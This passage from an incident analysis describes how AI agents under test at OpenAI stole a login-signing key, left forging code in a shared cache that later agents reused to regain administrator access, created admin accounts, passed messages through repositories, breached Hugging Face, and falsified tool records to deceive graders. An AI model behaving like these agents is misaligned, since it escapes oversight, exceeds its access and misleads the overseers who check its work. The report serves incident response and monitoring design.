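The new service was also compromised. On 13 July, agents stole the key it used to sign administrator logins. They, or other agents in the same incident, left a copy of key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging logins in a part of the Artifactory cache that anyone in the environment could read.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found this material during a separate test. They decrypted the key and used it to regain administrator access. They needed no memory of the earlier tests, because the cache had preserved what the previous agents had learned. After an incident, a shared cache that agents can write to therefore needs the same inspection as a memory file.

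OpenAI points out that agents that can create new administrator logins don't have to leave a program running on the machine. A search for malicious programs could therefore find nothing while the agents still had a way back in. Replacing the signing key would have made the stolen copy useless, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had noticed the theft before 19 July. The failure on 19 July differs from the one on 8 July because the clean-up of 5 and 6 July couldn't have removed a key that the agents stole a week later.

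OpenAI's second response was much broader. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. The company began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

### Attempts to alter the record

OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records changed what its graders and monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues, however, found some falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, although they may have missed subtler ones. The two findings conflict unless OpenAI's monitors used a different record, or OpenAI was referring only to changes in entries already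 stored.

The investigators found no case where an agent managed to delete or edit an earlier transcript entry. That supports keeping the main log where agents can't write to it. But such a log can still receive false information, and investigators can expose it only with a record from another source.

The finding also doesn't show that the logs remained safe after 13 July. Agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, including the credentials for its monitoring sensors, and the outside investigators had no transcripts from that period.

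The models' reasoning was useful evidence. Agents often openly described their attempts to deceive the grader, and the investigators found no evidence that the agents had tried to disguise their reasoning to fool it. Investigators can't assume that other models will be as open.

### What the outside investigation could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. They confirmed several central points of OpenAI's account: agents in separate tests communicated through Artifactory, shared Hugging Face credentials there and joined the attack in large numbers. The agents lost access on 13 July, which matches Hugging Face's account.

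Other parts depend on OpenAI's own statements. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. It didn't cover the early traces from April and May, the events of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

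The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts shows how easily missing evidence can go unnoticed. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test the set, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. After repeating the test on a larger scale, OpenAI estimated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

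OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by searching for any use of the board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for another six. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Any operator with two records of the same events can sample entries from one and look for them in the other to estimate how much is missing, though this can't reveal actions that neither record contains.

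OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, more than 11 days after the first message. By then, agents had twice gained administrator access to the service that stored the messages. The investigators saw no successful deletions and thought significant changes were unlikely, but they couldn't rule them out. Copying each message to another host as it arrived would have left agents only seconds, rather than days, to change or delete it first.

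The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times from clock readings that happened to appear in the text, then checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They still couldn't explain why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, which they could have checked if OpenAI's logs had recorded why each session ended.

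### Changes to monitoring and response

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. About two thirds of the recovered actions had taken place over a weekend.

OpenAI is adding common monitoring of accounts, networks and administrative actions across its research systems, with more sensors on individual machines. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use to training and evaluations, where coverage had been thinner than for its internal coding agents. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and is defining who has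 the authority to stop one.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach. But the company made the estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it does not state in its report how it tested the monitors or how often they raise false alarms.

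Alerting staff earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests. On 27 June, responders received a genuine alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Staff are now instructed to pause unless they can show that an alert is false, which addresses that mistake more directly than faster detection does.
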